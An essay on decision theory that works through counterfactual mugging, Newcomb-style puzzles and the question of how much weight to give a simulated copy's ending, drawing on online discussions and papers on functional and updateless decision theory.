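One participant in an online discussion thought that if the predictor admitted you might be a simulation, you would face an even chance of ceasing to exist as soon as you answered, so you would try to keep your answer from the predictor. Withholding it makes sense only if the simulation runs until it answers. A copy that stalled for an hour would then gain an hour of life, worth about 0.06 of a good day. But the real person, thinking the same thoughts, would also waste an hour stalling. If the predictor sets a time limit, neither of them gains anything by stalling.

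### Paying $100 after losing the toss

In Newcomb's problem you can still hope to find the million. A harder case removes that hope. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines that Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

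½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

After the toss, you know that you are on the losing side, and paying seems to get you nothing.

If Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, paying may get you something. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs a copy of you, falsely tells it that the coin came up tails, and asks it for $100. Anyone who hears the request might be that copy, and if so, agreeing to pay earns the real person $10,000.

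One commenter thought the calculation should depend on how long the simulation runs. If Omega leaves it running, there are three equally likely cases: you are the simulation, you are real and the coin came up heads, or you are real and it came up tails. An agent who always pays loses $100 in two cases and gains $10,000 in the other, for an average gain of ($10,000 − $200) / 3, or about $3,267. If Omega shuts the simulation down at once, the commenter counted only the two real cases, so the average returns to $4,950.

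The commenter excluded the short-lived simulation because the $100 it hands over would never have bought anything. That makes sense for counting money, but it makes an early shutdown look like an improvement, since the average rises by about $1,683 when the copy ends. Neither figure includes the copy's own loss. Including it would not change whether you should pay, because Omega shuts the simulation down whether or not the simulation pays.

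The copy's ending would matter if you could decide before the toss whether to play at all. Omega runs a copy only after heads, so the expected loss is half of wL, where w is the weight you give the copy's good and L is the number of good days you count as lost when it ends. If a good day is worth $200 to you, that loss is 100wL dollars, and the game is worth playing if wL is below 49.5 good days. An agent who gives the copy full weight and counts its ending as a loss of one day should play, and can expect to come out $4,850 ahead. An agent who counts it as a loss of 14,600 days should play only if w is below about 0.0034. In Nesov's story you don't get this choice, because Omega appears after the toss.

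### Counting copies as chances

Treating each copy as one more chance of who you might be gives sensible answers when there is only one copy, but it can go badly wrong with two. In a variation that another commenter proposed, Omega asks for $101 after tails and gives only $100 after heads, and it runs two simulations to make its prediction. Anyone who hears the request could be either simulation or the real person, so the chance of being a simulation seems to be 2/3. Paying then appears to be worth

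2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

But an agent who always pays gains $100 half the time and loses $101 the other half, so it loses an average of 50 cents per game, even though it believes each time that paying is a good bet.

The sum counts the same $100 twice. Both simulations have to agree to pay before the real person gets a single $100, so they can't each be responsible for the whole amount. If we credit each with $50, the sum becomes 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, which is about −$0.33, and the agent rightly refuses.

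We could instead change the chances. Philosophers disagree about whether you should think heads more likely because it would produce more copies of you. Those who say no would give heads a chance of one half however many simulations Omega runs, and they get the correct figure of −50 cents without splitting the $100. But making both corrections undervalues paying. If Omega asked for $60 instead of $101, paying would be worth $20 on average, yet an agent who halved the credit and also kept heads at one half would calculate ½ × $50 − ½ × $60 = −$5 and refuse.

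*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines when an agent that counts its possible copies can follow the policy it would have chosen in advance. The agent uses causal decision theory and considers itself more likely to be in a position the more copies of itself it would expect to find there. Earlier work had shown that when every prediction comes from exact copies, such an agent can always follow that policy without wanting to deviate. The paper extends this result to many predictors that don't use exact copies, but the result fails for some predictors whose forecasts jump when the agent changes its policy slightly.

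Even when the result holds, worse policies may pass the same test. Suppose Omega hands over the $100 only if both simulations agree to pay. If you expect the other simulation to pay, your refusal would lose the real person $100, so paying looks $33 better and you have no reason to change. If you expect it to refuse, paying achieves nothing, so you have no reason to stop refusing. You would have to calculate from before the toss to find out that refusing is better. In one example in Cooper and colleagues, a policy that passes the test is the worst one available.

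A single copy's answer may also make no difference. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, so each simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree. If all three are certain to take one box, none of them can change the prediction alone. The best strategy is therefore to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and both boxes otherwise. It earns an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box.

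Counting each copy as a chance of being that copy can also give an agent a bad reason to avoid creating copies. *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a player who can press "sim" or "not sim". Pressing "sim" gives the player 1 unit and creates a thousand simulated players who face what looks like the same choice, while "not sim" gives 0.9 and creates nobody. Each simulated player gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim". All the players, including the original, care only about their own payoffs and will make the same choice.

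Everyone who exists does better by 0.1 with "sim". But an agent who plans to press "sim" should expect to be one of 1,001 players, nearly all of them simulated, who get an average of 201 / 1,001, or about 0.2. An agent who plans to press "not sim" can be sure of being real and getting 0.9. This comparison makes "not sim" look better, just as the even-chance rule for two futures made running a copy for one day look like a loss of twenty years.

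One reader compared this to erasing the evidence for global warming from everyone's minds, which would make people expect fewer disasters without preventing any. Pressing "sim" makes a player less sure of being the one who gets 1, but it takes nothing from that player.

Here the loss assigned to a copy's ending, L, can affect which choice is better, because the choice determines whether the copies exist. If the simulated players end after the game and the agent gives their payoffs the same weight as its own, pressing "sim" is worth 1 + 1,000 × (0.2 − L). This is more than the alternative's 0.9 if L is below about 0.2.

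### Does opening the second box kill you?

In *Newcomb Variant*, lsusr (2023) uses the copy's ending as a reason to choose one way. You open the first of two boxes and find $100. Omega has predicted what you would do on seeing the $100. It put $100 in each box if it predicted that you would leave the second one shut, and nothing in either if it predicted that you would open it. Should you open the second box?

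lsusr says no. Omega doesn't make mistakes, so a real person who was going to open the second box would have found the first one empty. If you see $100 and open the second box anyway, you must be in Omega's simulation, and opening the box "ends the simulation and kills you".

A reader called Ben agreed that you should leave the box shut, but not for that reason. Omega will end the simulation whatever you do, so leaving the box shut doesn't give a simulated person a full and happy life. If you would open it, the simulated you finds $200 and ends, and the real you finds two empty boxes. If you wouldn't, the simulated you finds $100 and ends, and the real you keeps $100. The simulation gains nothing lasting in either case, and leaving the box shut benefits only the person who goes on living. Another reader, Elias, added that your choice can reveal that you are in a simulation but can't cause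 you to be in one.

Some early comments seem to contradict this because they answer a different puzzle. lsusr had accidentally swapped the $100 and the $0, so Omega rewarded people who opened the second box. Readers who said you should obviously open it were right about that version. lsusr later acknowledged the mistake and corrected it.

But if Omega really would stop the simulation when the second box opened and otherwise let it run for another day, the threat would be real, and we would still need to know how much it should count. A reader, lionrock, objected that lsusr assumes a simulation would rather live, and that you have to put a dollar value on life before you can compare it with $100. If a good day is worth $200, another day would be worth more than the contents of the box, but another ten minutes would be worth only about $2.

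Such a threat could matter if you assign a probability to being each copy, because the money alone may not settle your choice. If you are real, opening the second box gains you $100. If you are the simulation, opening it costs the real you $100, assuming the real you would leave the box shut. If you are equally likely to be either, the expected gain and loss cancel out, so even a small extra loss to the simulation for opening the box would be enough reason to leave it shut. If you compare whole policies instead, you would leave the box shut even without the threat, since that policy earns $100 and opening the box earns nothing.

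### When somebody runs copies to put pressure on you

In lsusr's puzzle, the simulation exists to make a prediction. Rolf Nelson instead proposed creating simulations of an agent to influence the real one, and someone discussing the proposal worked out a small example. An agent has to choose C or D without knowing whether she is real or simulated. She thinks the two are equally likely, and she knows that somebody made the simulation only to push the real agent towards C.

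| | If she is real | If she is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| C | −10 | +10 |
| D | +50 | −100 |

If both cases count equally, C is worth 0 on average and D is worth −25, so the pressure works. But she may think that what happens in a simulation matters less than what happens in reality. Let v be the weight she gives to simulated outcomes. C is better if

−10 + 10v > 50 − 100v,

which means that v has to be above 6/11, or about 0.55. The participant tried a weight of 0.001, and at that weight D wins easily.

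Whether a low weight is reasonable depends on what the numbers stand for. Another participant distinguished benefits that are as good in a simulation, such as pleasure, from accomplishments, which may need a world that nobody can edit at will. A simulated novelist whose book vanishes with the simulation may have accomplished very little. But if the −100 is pain and the simulation feels it as the agent would, it is hard to see why the pain should count for only half as much, let alone a thousandth.

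The −100 could also stand for the loss from the simulation's ending. Suppose the simulation survives if it plays C and ends if it plays D. If the size of that loss is L instead of 100, the threshold becomes 60 / (10 + L). When L is below 50, no weight up to 1 makes C better. The greater the loss an agent sees in a copy's ending, the easier that agent is to coerce by threatening to end one. Running more simulations strengthens the threat. With ten of them, the agent has ten chances in eleven of being simulated, and if L is 100, C becomes better at any weight above about 0.055.

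An agent may be able to avoid the pressure by being someone who plays D regardless. Whoever applies the pressure can then foresee that it won't work and has no reason to run the simulations. This is risky, because if someone runs them anyway, every simulated agent loses 100. But giving in is also risky, since it gives others a reason to try the same thing.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Several decision theories avoid counting copies by having the agent choose a policy, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines as a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. Under one of these, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent does whatever would have seemed best before it learned which situation it was in. Functional decision theory is closely related. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say that an agent should treat its decision as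 the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The agent and the predictor's model of it both compute this function, so the agent accounts for both effects without guessing which of the two it is.

Such an agent can pay Omega without putting any value on the simulation's end. Let c be the penalty in dollars, which could be anything from nothing to millions. Omega runs the simulation after heads whether the agent is a payer or a refuser, so the two policies are worth

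pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × ($10,000 − c)

refuse: ½ × $0 + ½ × ($0 − c)

The difference is $4,950 for every value of c. The number of simulations doesn't matter either. When Omega asks for $101 and gives $100, paying is worth 50 cents less than refusing, whether Omega runs no simulations, two or a thousand.

Some people don't accept that you should stick to a policy after losing the toss. You never promised to pay, and once the coin has come up tails, the $10,000 is gone. A reader of Nesov's post tried to make paying seem more natural with a story about a lottery. Two tickets are left, one of which will win $10,000, and your friend Bob buys one for you for $100 while you are out. The ticket loses, but most people would probably still pay Bob back. Another reader replied that you have a friendship to protect with Bob, but not with Omega.

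A symmetrical version makes a better case for paying, because the payer is better off every time, not just on average. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900, while someone who ignores the other outcome never pays and gets nothing.

A predictor could also reward the opposite policy. Nesov's readers invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. The right policy therefore depends on which predictors you expect to meet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every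 possible situation.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought functional decision theory into the academic journals, but many philosophers remain unconvinced. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that academic decision theorists mostly don't take it seriously. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that taking both boxes can be rational even if people who irrationally take one end up richer. The dispute is about whether to judge an agent by its act or by its policy. Neither side's argument requires counting the end of the simulation as a loss to the agent.

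### Predictors who don't run copies

Aaronson's argument depends on the predictor having to run a copy of you. A commenter, Wolfgang, doubted this, since the predictor only has to know which box you will pick, and copying a small part of your brain may be enough for that. Aaronson answered that you could make the choice depend on any part of your mind you liked. Wolfgang replied that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it.

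People often predict things without running a copy of them. A chess beginner can be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing a single move. A programmer who sees that the last line of a long calculation returns 42 whatever came before can skip the rest. Nesov replied to lsusr that somebody can prove a program has a certain property without running it, and that analysing your decision needn't reproduce your thoughts.

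Neal describes a predictor who could exist today. In his example, the players come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they read and perhaps in how they reason about the boxes. With enough data on previous players, a predictor might be right 80% of the time using only church membership lists or library records. This predictor makes no copy of you, so you know that you are the real person and that your choice can't affect what is in the box. Neal therefore recommends taking both boxes. He thinks only a predictor who is right nearly every time would have to simulate people's thoughts.

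Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. If something is certain to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should choose as if you might be it. That could be a good way to make decisions, but it gives no reason to count the prediction's end as a loss. A proof or a row in a table has no experiences and no future to lose, so its L is zero no matter how closely it matches your choice.

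If you mind the ending of copies, you have a reason to be easy to predict. A predictor doesn't need to simulate somebody who always takes one box and says so, but it may have to simulate somebody who decides by counting the letters in childhood memories.
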